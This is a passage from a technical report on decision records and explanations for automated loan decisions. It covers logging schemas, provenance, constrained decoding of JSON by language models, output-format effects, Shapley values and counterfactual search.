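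To protect privacy, the schema by default stores hashes of personal data instead of the data itself. An auditor can use the hashes to confirm that two records used the same income, but they would not show an applicant that the income was wrong. Solozobov suggests encrypting values that authorised auditors must be able to read.

He also expects that busy systems could not keep a full record of every decision, because of six trade-offs. Complete inputs and rule paths take up storage. Saving records in batches is faster but makes the time of each one less precise. Wider time slots in some hash structures make two hashes more likely to coincide. A blockchain shared by several organisations becomes harder to tamper with as more of them join, but also slower. Secure processors are the fastest option but need special hardware with little memory. Logging each decision before acting on it causes a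 delay, while logging it afterwards may leave gaps.

He proposes three tiers of evidence. Every decision gets a `lightweight` record of about 200 to 500 bytes with ten required fields. Decisions that cross a risk threshold get a `sampled` record of 2 to 5 kilobytes, and high-stakes decisions get a `full` record of 5 to 20 kilobytes. One of the ten required fields, `evidence_tier`, lets an auditor tell a record that is short by design from one with missing data.

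Solozobov says he extrapolated his speed estimates from other people's systems. His lowest estimate is that a single hash chain could handle about three full records a second. That is over 250,000 a day, so a lender would probably have no reason to keep less than the full record of each loan refusal. The speed limits matter more for checking card payments or running online advertising.

### ISO, IEEE and W3C standards

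Solozobov searched four research databases for decision-logging formats with published field definitions and counted more than 25. Each covered only part of what he wanted. His review includes standards from three bodies that might have been expected to settle the matter:

- ISO 42001, on the management of AI, prescribes what an organisation should record but gives no data model.
- IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency for developers, users and affected people. It does not define a record for a single decision.
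- W3C's PROV-DM does define a data model, but for the origins of data. It has no fields for confidence or for human overrides.

Solozobov is arguing for his own schema and describes only eight of the other formats in detail, so this is not an independent survey.

### Explanations from provenance records

PROV-DM can help explain decisions, though it may not have been designed for that. It describes how something came about by linking three kinds of item: *entities*, such as a loan application; *activities*, such as scoring it; and *agents*, such as a loan officer or a credit agency. The links have names like `used`, `wasGeneratedBy` and `wasAttributedTo`.

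In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) tried this on an imaginary loan company during a three-month project with the UK Information Commissioner's Office. The company's model estimated the chance that a borrower would not repay. The system approved applications automatically if the chance was at most 20 percent, rejected them if it was above 50 percent, and passed the rest to a loan officer, whom the researchers simulated.

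They then listed thirteen kinds of question people might ask, such as whether a human was involved or where the company got its data. Each kind has a query and a text template. To answer a question, the software runs the query on the provenance record and puts the results into the template. For the question about human involvement, for example, the answer can be that a credit officer reviewed the automated recommendation, along with the officer's name and the documents used.

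A summary from a template like this cannot bring in a factor that the record does not contain. The phi-2 explanation in the first section came from a language model, which had no such restriction. But if a reason is missing from the record, the template cannot supply it. In application 48, the model put the chance of non-repayment at 35 percent and recommended approval, but the officer rejected the application. The record links the officer's decision to the application, the credit history, the credit score and the recommendation, but it does not give the officer's reason for disagreeing, which Solozobov's schema would have required.

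The model itself also remains a black box. A `used` link shows that the model received a piece of data, but Huynh and colleagues point out that the data may have had no effect on the result. They suggest calculating each input's contribution to find out.

The demonstrator answers eight of the thirteen kinds of question. The researchers left out three on fairness and bias because nobody agrees on the definitions, and two on company procedures because the necessary records lay outside the software. They did not test whether loan applicants understood the answers.

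Some of the same researchers went on to classify explanations themselves. Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024), in *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, worked with partners in finance and education and arrived at nine dimensions:

| Dimension | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Source | Whether the requirement comes from law, official guidance or company policy |
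| Timing | Before or after the event it explains |
| Autonomy | Sent automatically or on request |
| Trigger | The event that prompts it |
| Content | What it must include, how sensitive that is and who may see it |
| Scope | One case or every case |
| Explainability goal | To help someone understand or to help them act |
| Intended recipient | For example, the applicant, a regulator or an auditor |
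| Criticality | Mandatory or recommended |

These labels would fill a gap in the decision record, which contains nothing about who should read each field. Choosing the right label is important but hard for factor weights. Tsakalakis and colleagues use a credit model's weights as an example of content restricted to internal use. Yet when they classify what the GDPR and the related UK guidance call for, they list the key weights among the information for the person affected. A lender using the typology would still have to decide whether to show that person the weights.

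They also adopt the UK guidance's list of minimum content for explaining a fully automated decision: the information used, the rationale, the key decision points, the alternatives and why the organisation did not choose them, how to ask for a review, and how to appeal. A decision record has no field for the review and appeal instructions, which an applicant who wants to object will need first.

### The Portland prototype

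*Decision Receipts* (2026) puts the instructions for objecting on the notice itself. It is a prototype built at a civic hackathon in August 2026, and the city of Portland, Oregon, does not use it. Its version of the city's *Inventory of AI use* (2026) has a banner labeling it a concept demonstration. The web pages and notices look like the city's real ones, but the AI systems, people and cases are imaginary.

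Since March 2026, a city rule has required Portland to disclose its use of AI. A proposed "receipt" would define what a resident should receive, which its makers argue nobody has worked out. It answers six questions: what happened, whether an automated system was involved, what the system did and was not allowed to do, what information it used, who had the final say, and how to challenge or correct the decision.

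A single JSON file supplies three levels of detail. The first is a box with plain answers to the six questions. The second adds the factors, how much each one mattered, which city system each fact came from and what the human reviewer did. The third is a log of every step, showing when it happened and whether a person or a system did it. The web page and the posted letter both come from this file, so they should not contradict each other.

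In the main example, city records gave 1923 as the year a house was built, when the correct year was 1993. The owner saw the date on the receipt and had it corrected, and the city dropped a condition it had attached to its decision.

Every file must have a `status` from a fixed list, and the examples all have the status `hypothetical`. This requirement stops people from leaving the label out but not from choosing the wrong one, so the makers' claim that it prevents a hypothetical case from passing as a real one is a little too strong. A digital signature would at least show who issued the file and whether anyone had changed it since. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an August draft and not an approved standard, proposes signed JSON receipts. These contain a decision, the name of the tool and the time, so they would protect an explanation only if someone added one.

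### Comparison of the formats

The points in a PMML scorecard can only come from the model itself, not from a later calculation or a language model. The other formats are better at recording the source of the inputs than the source of the explanation. PROV-DM could record both, because a lender could enter each weight as an entity and link it to the program that produced it. The loan demonstrator did not do this, since it had no weights.

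| Format | Decision | Confidence | Summary | Factor weights | Counterfactual | Where values came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMG's `Scorecard` | Yes | No | No | Ranked reason codes, without points | No | No field for it |
| Calibrated Explanations | No, only a prediction | Prediction with an interval | No | Yes, with intervals | Alternatives, which may not change the decision | Optional, for the explanation as a whole |
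| Solozobov's schema | Yes, before and after an override | Yes | Only a person's reasons | No | No | Source and version of each input |
| Huynh and colleagues' demonstrator | Yes | Chance of non-repayment | Answers from templates | No | No | Inputs, recommendation and decision |
| *Decision Receipts* (prototype) | Yes | None described | Answers to six questions | How much each factor mattered | None described | City system behind each fact |

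## How a language model is made to fill in the record

Suppose the lender replaces its points rule with a language model that reads each application and writes the whole decision record. The prompt can ask for JSON, but the model may still add a greeting, omit a bracket or add an extra field, which prevents the lender's software from reading the record. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open-weight models, which anyone can download, for answers in JSON and three other formats. The share of answers in a valid format was 55.7 percent, and it rose to 92.2 percent with *constrained decoding*.

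Constrained decoding means generating text while blocking every token that would break a given format. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

### From JSON Schema to grammar

Here is a JSON Schema for a record with only two fields:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision": {"enum": ["refused", "approved"]},
    "summary": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["decision", "summary"],
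  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` lists the allowed values, and the last line forbids extra fields. Software translates the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that can build every permitted text and no other. In simplified form:

```
record    = '{"decision": ' decision ', "summary": ' string '}'
decision  = '"refused"' | '"approved"'
string    = '"' character* '"'
```

Each rule replaces the name on the left with the pieces on the right. Text in single quotes goes into the output unchanged, the bar means "or", and the star means any number of characters. Starting from `record` and applying the rules until no names are left produces a valid record.

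The language model then writes the record one token at a time:

1. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software works out from the grammar which tokens could come next. At the start, only an opening bracket fits, or a longer token that begins with one.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to one again.
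5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 1.

This guarantees the format only if the model finishes. A record that reaches the length limit before its closing bracket is still broken.

### How a blocked answer disappears

Suppose the model reaches the decision field and gives "refused" a probability of 0.5, "approved" 0.3 and "refer to a person" 0.2. The schema allows only the first two, which total 0.8. Step 4 divides each by that total, so "refused" becomes 0.625 and "approved" becomes 0.375. The record will contain either a refusal or an approval, and it won't show that the model gave "refer to a person" a probability of 0.2.

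This calculation treats each answer as a single token, but models often split words into pieces, and then the result can depend on spelling. If "refused" and "refer to a person" both begin with the token "ref", that token has a probability of 0.7, and the grammar allows it because it can still lead to "refused". After "ref", the grammar blocks "er" and leaves only "used", so the whole probability of a referral goes to refusal.

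| Answer | Before blocking | After, with one token per answer | After, with a shared "ref" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.7 |
| Approved | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| Refer to a person | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues describe this kind of blocking as myopic because it doesn't account for where the remaining tokens lead. Some methods aim for the probabilities in the third column regardless of how the words are split, but they can only approximate them because calculating them exactly is impractical.

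Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking cannot lower the chance of the right answer if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. The new probability is the old one divided by a number no greater than one. If this applicant deserves approval, the chance of that answer rises from 0.3 to 0.375, or stays at 0.3 if the words share a token. But if a person should review the case, the chance of a correct answer drops from 0.2 to zero. The lender can prevent this by adding "refer to a person" to the `enum`.

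Blocking can also inflate the figure in the confidence field. If software takes that figure from the probabilities after blocking, it would record 0.625 or 0.7 for a refusal that the model gave a probability of 0.5 before blocking.

### Field order

Most language models generate text from left to right, and each token depends on everything before it. Factors written before the decision can therefore influence it, while factors written afterward depend on the decision already made.

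The example record in the first section begins with the decision and the confidence. That order is harmless for a points rule, because the program finishes its calculation before it prints anything. A language model that filled in the same record without reasoning first would commit to a refusal before listing any factors. A developer can easily cause this by accident. JSON Schema attaches no meaning to the order of fields, so the software that builds the grammar has to choose an order, usually the one in which the developer listed them.

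Field names matter for a similar reason. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that the model generates each name before its value, so the name influences the value. A field called `reasons_for_refusal`, placed before the decision, would make a refusal more likely.

Experiments differ on whether a model should give its reasons before its answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a structured reasoning prompt called STAR lost its benefit when the output had to begin with the conclusion. On a task of choosing among statements about an image, however, *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports better results with the answer first, with the larger model's error score falling from 0.092 to 0.050. The system's developers put the answer first so that the model's own remarks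 about wrong statements would not influence its choice. When reasons came first in one of their tests, 16 of 500 outputs ended before the model had given any answer. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that the effect of order depended on the model, with LLaVA much more sensitive than Qwen-VL.

Many models now reason at length before they write the first field, so they may have settled on a decision by then. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) examined when models settle on a solution to logic puzzles. The experimenters cut each model's reasoning at nine points, generated 16 continuations from each point and measured the model's commitment to its final solution. Commitment grew over much of the reasoning and jumped by 11 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, around the first trial assignment. Earlier tests described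 in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* suggest that on questions that depend mainly on knowledge, a model often has its answer before it starts to reason.

Diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right, so the position of a field in their output is even weaker evidence of when they settled its content. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that such a model can settle its final answer before it has settled the reasoning printed above it.

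A sensible order for an ordinary language model to fill in the fields is factors, decision, confidence, counterfactual and summary. The counterfactual has to follow the decision because it describes how to reverse that decision. Factors written first can affect the decision, but only tests of the reported weights can show whether they did.

### One call or two

A lender can get the decision and the explanation in one call to the model, or make a second call for the explanation. If the second call includes the reasoning from the first, the model only has to put that reasoning into the record's fields. If it includes only the application and the outcome, the model has to come up with new reasons. Geng and colleagues' language models, in a similar position, did little better than chance without worked examples.

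Lee and colleagues tested using two calls, the first to answer in ordinary text with no mention of a format, and the second to convert that answer into JSON or another format. This was significantly more accurate than asking for the format at once in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and less accurate in 2. Using one call but letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad first raised accuracy in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11.

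Two calls take longer and use about twice as many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues instead let the model reason freely and begin the blocking only when it produces a trigger token. This added fewer than 15 tokens in their experiments.

A second call can also miscopy the decision. The lender's program can avoid this by copying the decision into the record and leaving only the other fields to the model. These experiments scored the answers and not the explanations, so they support letting the model think before it formats, but they do not show that the reasons in the record are the ones that affected the decision.

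### Whether the format changes the answer

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues reported that language models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter restrictions harmed their reasoning more. The software company dottxt replied the same year in *Say What You Mean*. According to Nguyen and colleagues, dottxt objected that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained answers was unfair. In 2025 Banerjee and colleagues proved that restricting a model to a grammar with a finite set of outputs and no room for reasoning limits the problems it can solve.

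Lee and colleagues then separated the effect of requesting a format from that of blocking tokens. On maths, science and logic questions, the six open-weight models lost an average of 3.9 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and only a further 1.6 when the software also blocked tokens. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when answering in JSON.

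*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) nevertheless found a large loss of accuracy for Haiku 4.5. Fan gave each model 100 competition maths problems and included a control prompt that asked for the same content as the JSON instructions but accepted ordinary prose. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Brief prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
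| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Differences in setup help explain the two results for Haiku. Lee and colleagues asked for two fields, the reasoning and the answer. Fan used harder problems and 1,774 characters of instructions, which required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, state its approach, give checked steps and then answer. Haiku lost accuracy largely because it ran out of tokens. When it reasoned freely first and wrote the JSON afterwards, it got 82.0 percent right. A shortage of tokens is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o mini's loss, which remained when the model had four times as many.

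A decision record with five fields and a list of factors may be closer to Fan's long format than to the two-field one. Leaving out the reasoning to shorten the record could be worse. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call, a common way to get structured output, its score fell to 10 percent because it wrote only the required fields and no reasoning.

In Fan's tests, JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points on easy school maths. On a harder competition, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent, or 7 problems out of 133. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same and found that blocking combined with limits on the answer, such as exactly four letters, consistently raised the accuracy of eleven smaller models. On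 this evidence, the main risk is making a model solve a hard problem and fill in a form at the same time.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether an emotional story would sway eight language models when written rules made it irrelevant. The models decided on loans, grade appeals and medical triage, which are a better guide to loan applications than maths problems are. One loan applicant had a credit score of 672 when the rules required 680. Their measure, *outcome shift*, is the approval rate with an emotional story minus the approval rate with a neutral text of similar length. It was −0.5 percentage points when the models answered in JSON and −0.8 in free text, a difference that Chun and Elkins report as 0.2 after rounding.

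The result covers only how much irrelevant stories sway a model's decisions, with margins of error of about 4 points either way. It does not show that the two formats lead to the same decisions or to equally accurate ones. A model that approved 30 percent of cases in JSON and 60 percent in free text, whatever the story, would have an outcome shift of zero in both formats.

Chun and Elkins also tested whether a field for listing inadmissible facts had protected the models. When they removed that field and the list of facts used, the outcome shift changed by 0.8 points. But their template put the decision first, so a model that followed it would have listed the inadmissible facts too late to affect its decision.

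The format can affect numbers more than decisions. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compared scores from three language models acting as judges. It attributed 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the structure of the scores, such as how often two answers tied, to the permitted scoring format, and less than 0.5 percent to the choice of judge. A confidence field that allows only "low", "medium" and "high" will likewise give many different cases the same rating. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that changing the score format raised or lowered the ratings but left their ranking much the same. A lender that changes the format should therefore reconsider any fixed threshold, such as letting the model act alone when its confidence is above 0.75.

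### What a validator can and cannot check

A validator is a program that checks a finished record. JSON Schema can check types, required fields and allowed values. Adding up the weights or comparing a factor with the application takes a few lines of ordinary code.

| Field | A validator can check that | It cannot check that |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | It is one of the allowed values | It is right |
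| Confidence | It is a number from 0 to 1 | It is calibrated |
| Factor names and values | They match the fields in the application | The application is correct |
| Factor weights | They are numbers and sum to one | They match what drove the decision |
| Counterfactual | It changes a real input to a permitted value | The applicant could make the change |
| Summary | It is present and not too long | It is true |

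The program can check that the weights sum to one if they are stated importances, but if they are contributions, it should compare their sum with the score instead. It cannot check whether a counterfactual is valid from the record alone, because that requires running the decision system again.

A false record can easily pass the checks. If a model swapped the weights for debt and years in the job, they would still sum to one and every name would still match an input. Lee and colleagues found a more obvious failure when they made GPT-5.4 nano produce XML with blocking switched on. The model often put placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. The format was correct, but accuracy fell by 59 percentage points.

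### Labelling the source of each value

A validator cannot tell whether a weight is true, but a schema can require the record to include where the weight came from. None of the published formats in the previous section has a required field for this. The following schema adds one to every part of the explanation:

```json
{
  "$defs": {
    "labelled": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
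        "value": {},
        "source": {"enum": ["calculated", "self_reported"]},
        "method": {"type": "string"}
      },
      "required": ["value", "source", "method"]
    }
  },
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "factors": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "name": {"enum": ["debt_to_income_ratio", "income_thousands", "years_in_job"]},
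          "weight": {"$ref": "#/$defs/labelled"}
        },
        "required": ["name", "weight"]
      }
    },
    "decision": {"enum": ["refused", "approved", "refer_to_person"]},
    "confidence": {"$ref": "#/$defs/labelled"},
    "counterfactual": {"$ref": "#/$defs/labelled"},
    "summary": {"$ref": "#/$defs/labelled"}
  },
  "required": ["factors", "decision", "confidence", "counterfactual", "summary"]
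}
```

The `$ref` lines reuse the definition at the top. A value is `calculated` if a program worked it out from the model's probabilities or from repeated runs, and `self_reported` if the language model wrote it when asked. The decision needs no label, because whatever the model writes there is the decision. Part of a finished record might look like this:

```json
{
  "confidence": {
    "value": 0.80,
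    "source": "calculated",
    "method": "8 of 10 runs refused"
  },
  "factors": [
    {
      "name": "debt_to_income_ratio",
      "weight": {
        "value": 0.5,
        "source": "self_reported",
        "method": "written in the same call, before the decision"
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The lender's program should add the `source` labels after the model has finished. If the language model filled in `source` itself, it could label an invented weight `calculated`, and the validator would accept it. The model therefore needs a simpler schema that contains only the values.

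Some values come partly from the model and partly from a program. If a program rescales the model's reported weights so that they sum to one, the weights should stay `self_reported`, with the rescaling noted under `method`. A counterfactual that the model wrote and a program then tested should also stay `self_reported`, and the test result can be noted in the same place, for example that a new run with a debt ratio of 30 gave an approval.

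## How factor weights and counterfactuals are calculated

Choosing a different baseline can change the main reason for a refusal, as the two sets of averages in the section on the law showed. Counterfactuals also depend on the choice of how to measure the size of a change.

### Contributions and baselines

When a rule adds up points, each factor's contribution is:

contribution = coefficient × (applicant's value − baseline value)

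The record in the first section used a baseline of zero, which describes a person with no income, no debt and no time in a job. The table below compares the refused applicant (income of 30,000 euros, debt ratio of 40 percent, 2 years in the job) with three other invented people. The average applicant here differs from the one in the section on the law.

| Baseline | Income, ratio, years | Score | Income | Debt ratio | Years in the job |
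|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 40, 25, 5 | 430 | −20 | −60 | −30 |
| Just-approved applicant | 28, 30, 2.4 | 360 | +4 | −40 | −4 |
| Best possible applicant | 100, 0, 20 | 800 | −140 | −160 | −180 |

In every row, the three contributions add up to the gap between the baseline's score and the applicant's 320, so each row is a correct account of the same refusal. Debt is the main reason in the first two rows. In the last row, the main reason is time in the job, because the applicant is 18 years short of the maximum and each year is worth 10 points. Income counts against the applicant in two rows and slightly in their favour in the other.

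The just-approved baseline is the best guide to why this applicant failed when a similar one passed. Using the best possible applicant as the baseline answers another fair question, where the applicant lost the most points, but it favours any factor with a distant maximum. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that neither method in the US commentary uses the pass mark itself as the baseline, and that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

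### Shapley values

Multiplying by a coefficient doesn't work if the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the lender adds a rule that anyone with a debt ratio above 35 and less than 3 years in the job loses a further 60 points. The applicant's score drops to 260. Relative to the average applicant's score, the high debt ratio alone would take off 60 points and the short time in the job alone would take off 30, but together they take off 150. The formula has to divide the extra 60 points between the two factors.

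The *Shapley value* of a factor is its average contribution over all orders in which the factors could be added. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it for sharing out the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Start with the average applicant, and switch one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value:

| Order | Debt ratio | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | −60 | −90 |
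| Years in the job first | −120 | −30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −90 | −60 |

Income contributes −20 in every order because it doesn't interact with anything. The three values add up to −170, the difference between 430 and 260.

For *n* factors, the Shapley value of factor *j* is the sum, over every set *S* of the other factors, of:

|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

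Here *v*(*S*) is the score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's, and |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*.

Each added factor doubles the number of sets, so the 24 factors in Geng and colleagues' credit models give more than 16 million. SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. It also usually replaces the single baseline person with a sample of people from the training data, so the weights depend on who is in the sample.

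The equal split of the extra 60 points is a convention and doesn't show how the lender makes decisions. The values are also a poor guide to what would happen if the applicant changed something. For example, staying in the job for one more year would gain 70 points, 10 for the year and 60 for avoiding the extra deduction, even though the calculation assigns only −60 to being three years below average.

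### What weights cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of mismatch can be extreme. It studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the baseline. It is *linear* if, for a model that only adds up separate effects, each factor gets the contribution it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method often used with neural networks, have both properties.

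Even with only one factor, a complete method's weights can fail to show how a small change in that factor would affect the score. Suppose two lenders score on income alone, and both give 430 points to the average income of 40,000 euros and 320 to an applicant's income of 30,000. Any complete method must give the applicant's income a contribution of −110 at both lenders. But the score may rise steadily with income at one lender, while at the other it may fall to 300 at an income of 33,000 before it recovers. A small pay rise would then help the applicant at the first lender and hurt at the second.

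The general proof works in much the same way. Whatever the model's behaviour near the applicant, one can change the model far away, where the baseline people are, until the weight reaches any chosen number. Someone who uses the weight to judge whether a higher income would help therefore has no guarantee of beating a coin toss. Formally, the worst-case rate of recognising models where an increase helps, plus the worst-case rate of recognising models where it does not, is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

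The theorem applies to models flexible enough to bend in this way, such as neural networks, but not to the original loan rule, which is linear. It describes a worst case, which may not reflect the model a lender actually uses, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems beyond the worst case. For a family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, they prove that the weight has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing about whether to raise or lower a factor. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the person could do better on tables of data, though not on images. The most reliable approach they offer is to repeatedly change the factor and rerun the model.

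Another problem arises when two factors rise and fall together, such as salary and monthly bank deposits. One model may rely mostly on salary and another, equally accurate, mostly on deposits. A faithful ranking of the factors must differ between the two models, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes that no ranking of such factors can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it puts every pair in order. Lean, a program for checking proofs, has verified the four-line core proof, but the proof doesn't show how often lenders will run into the problem. A lender can avoid the contradiction by reporting the two factors as tied.

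In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) judge an explanation by how much it narrows down what the model could be. SHAP values are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree. Counterfactuals are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a smooth function, since a smooth curve can take almost any shape between two known points. Both can become informative if the reader knows more about the model. For example, an applicant who knows that the loan rule is linear can work out how a further cut in debt would affect the result.

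### Searching for a counterfactual

The refused applicant is 40 points short under the original rule. Dividing 40 by each coefficient gives three counterfactuals: a debt ratio of 30, an income of 50,000 euros or 6 years in the job.

Most models have no coefficients to divide by. Wachter and colleagues instead search for an altered set of inputs, *x′*, that solves:

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ* (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

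- *x* is the person's actual data and *f* is the model, which stays fixed.
- *y′* is the target output, here 360 points. The squared term is a penalty for missing it.
- *d* is the distance between the altered data and the real data.
- *λ* (lambda) sets how much the target matters compared with the distance.

The program begins with a small *λ*, finds the best *x′*, then increases *λ* and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. In the loan example, suppose that only the debt ratio may change and that a change of 80 percentage points counts as a distance of 1. With *λ* at 0.0001, the best ratio is 33.9, which gives only 344 points. With *λ* at 0.001, it is 30.4, which gives 358 points, and at 0.01 it is 30.04, which gives just under 360. The score approaches the pass mark of 360 but never reaches it. The program must therefore round the ratio down or aim slightly above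 360. Otherwise, the record will contain an invalid counterfactual.

With a complex model, the search can also stop at an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, most methods now use rules of thumb that find a close counterfactual, not necessarily the closest. The counterfactual in the record is therefore meant to be minimal, but isn't guaranteed to be.

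### Which change is smallest

A smaller debt ratio, a higher income and more years in the job have different units, so the program needs a common scale. One option is to divide each change by the range of values that the factor can take. Let income range over 100 (thousand euros) and years in the job over 20, and try two ranges for the debt ratio:

| Change | Distance with a ratio range of 80 | Distance with a ratio range of 40 |
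|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio from 40 to 30 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Income from 30 to 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Years in the job from 2 to 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the same applicant and scoring rule, the lower debt ratio is the closest counterfactual when the wider range is used. With the narrower range, income and years in the job tie for closest, and debt is the furthest.

Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. They asked what would have to change for the prediction to be exactly average. One student had an entrance exam score of 36 and an earlier grade average of 3.9. Without scaling the factors, the answer was an exam score of 38.2 and a grade average of 1.2. When they divided each factor by its standard deviation, the answer was an exam score of 32.3 and a grade average of 3.8.

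They recommend dividing each change by the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median of people's distances from the median value. They add up the scaled changes without squaring them, which tends to produce counterfactuals with only a few altered factors. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that calculating this scale requires the training data. An outside auditor who can only send test cases to the model therefore can't check whether a counterfactual is the closest on the lender's scale.

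Barocas and colleagues object more fundamentally that the spread of the training data shows how people differ, not how hard it is for any of them to change. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The applicant cares about how much money, effort and time a change would take, which varies from person to person.

### When one change causes another

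*Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) defines a counterfactual as a change in some variables while "all other variables had remained constant". But a pay rise also lowers the debt ratio, and the effect is large for this applicant, who pays 12,000 euros a year on debt, or 40 percent of an income of 30,000 euros.

With an income of *y* thousand euros and the same payments, the ratio is 1,200/*y* percent and the score is 420 + 2*y* − 4,800/*y*. The score reaches 360 at an income of about 36,300 euros. This requires the applicant to earn about 6,300 euros more a year, rather than the 20,000 euros given by the standard counterfactual.

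The source of the extra income matters too. Barocas and colleagues compare moving to a better-paid job, which resets the time in the job, with waiting for a raise, which lengthens it. Their comparison gives these figures for the loan rule:

| Route | Income needed (euros) |
|---|---|
| Nothing but income changes | 50,000 |
| Raise now, same debt payments | 36,300 |
| New job now, same debt payments | 40,000 |
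| Raise after two more years in the job, same debt payments | 33,000 |

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out. They argue that counterfactuals can help people check their data for errors, and that errors can be independent even when the facts are not. If a clerk mistyped the income, the recorded debt ratio could still be correct, and 50,000 would be the right figure. They also say that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and explain. These arguments are a good defence of using counterfactuals to check data, but a weaker defence of using them to give advice. Linking income to the debt ratio requires no causal research, because income is part of the ratio's definition.

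Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, describe an alternative from Karimi and colleagues that recommends actions instead of altered values. It uses a causal model to work out how each action would affect every factor, then searches for the action with the lowest cost. The quality of the advice is limited by the quality of the causal model.

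### Changes a person can make

A search that knows nothing about people may recommend becoming younger. Developers prevent this with *actionability constraints*, which limit the changes that the search may consider. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, list six kinds:

| Constraint | Example from lending |
|---|---|
| The factor cannot change | Age |
| It can change in only one direction | A record of a recent payment |
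| It must be a whole number within limits | Late payments, from 0 to 12 |
| Exactly one category must apply | Owner, tenant or other |
| One value logically limits another | No savings account means no savings balance |
| One change causes another | A longer account history means a higher age |

The loan rule also needs constraints. Years in the job can increase by only one per year, so the counterfactual of 6 years means a four-year wait.

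Constraints can reveal that an applicant has no recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) proves that a linear model gives everybody recourse if it uses at least one factor that a person can raise or lower without limit. Income meets this condition in theory. An applicant 1,000 points short could make up the difference by earning another 500,000 euros a year, which is mathematically possible but unrealistic.

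They also show how one fixed trait can block recourse. Suppose a lender gives one point for each of five things an applicant can change, and requires five points. If it deducts two points for a past bankruptcy, nobody with a bankruptcy can score more than three. A counterfactual that removed the bankruptcy would be valid and might be minimal, but useless as advice.

### Several counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, which lets the applicant choose. Fokkema and colleagues give a mathematical reason for doing so, proving that for some models, no method that gives a single recommendation can always point towards a better outcome and also give similar advice to similar people.

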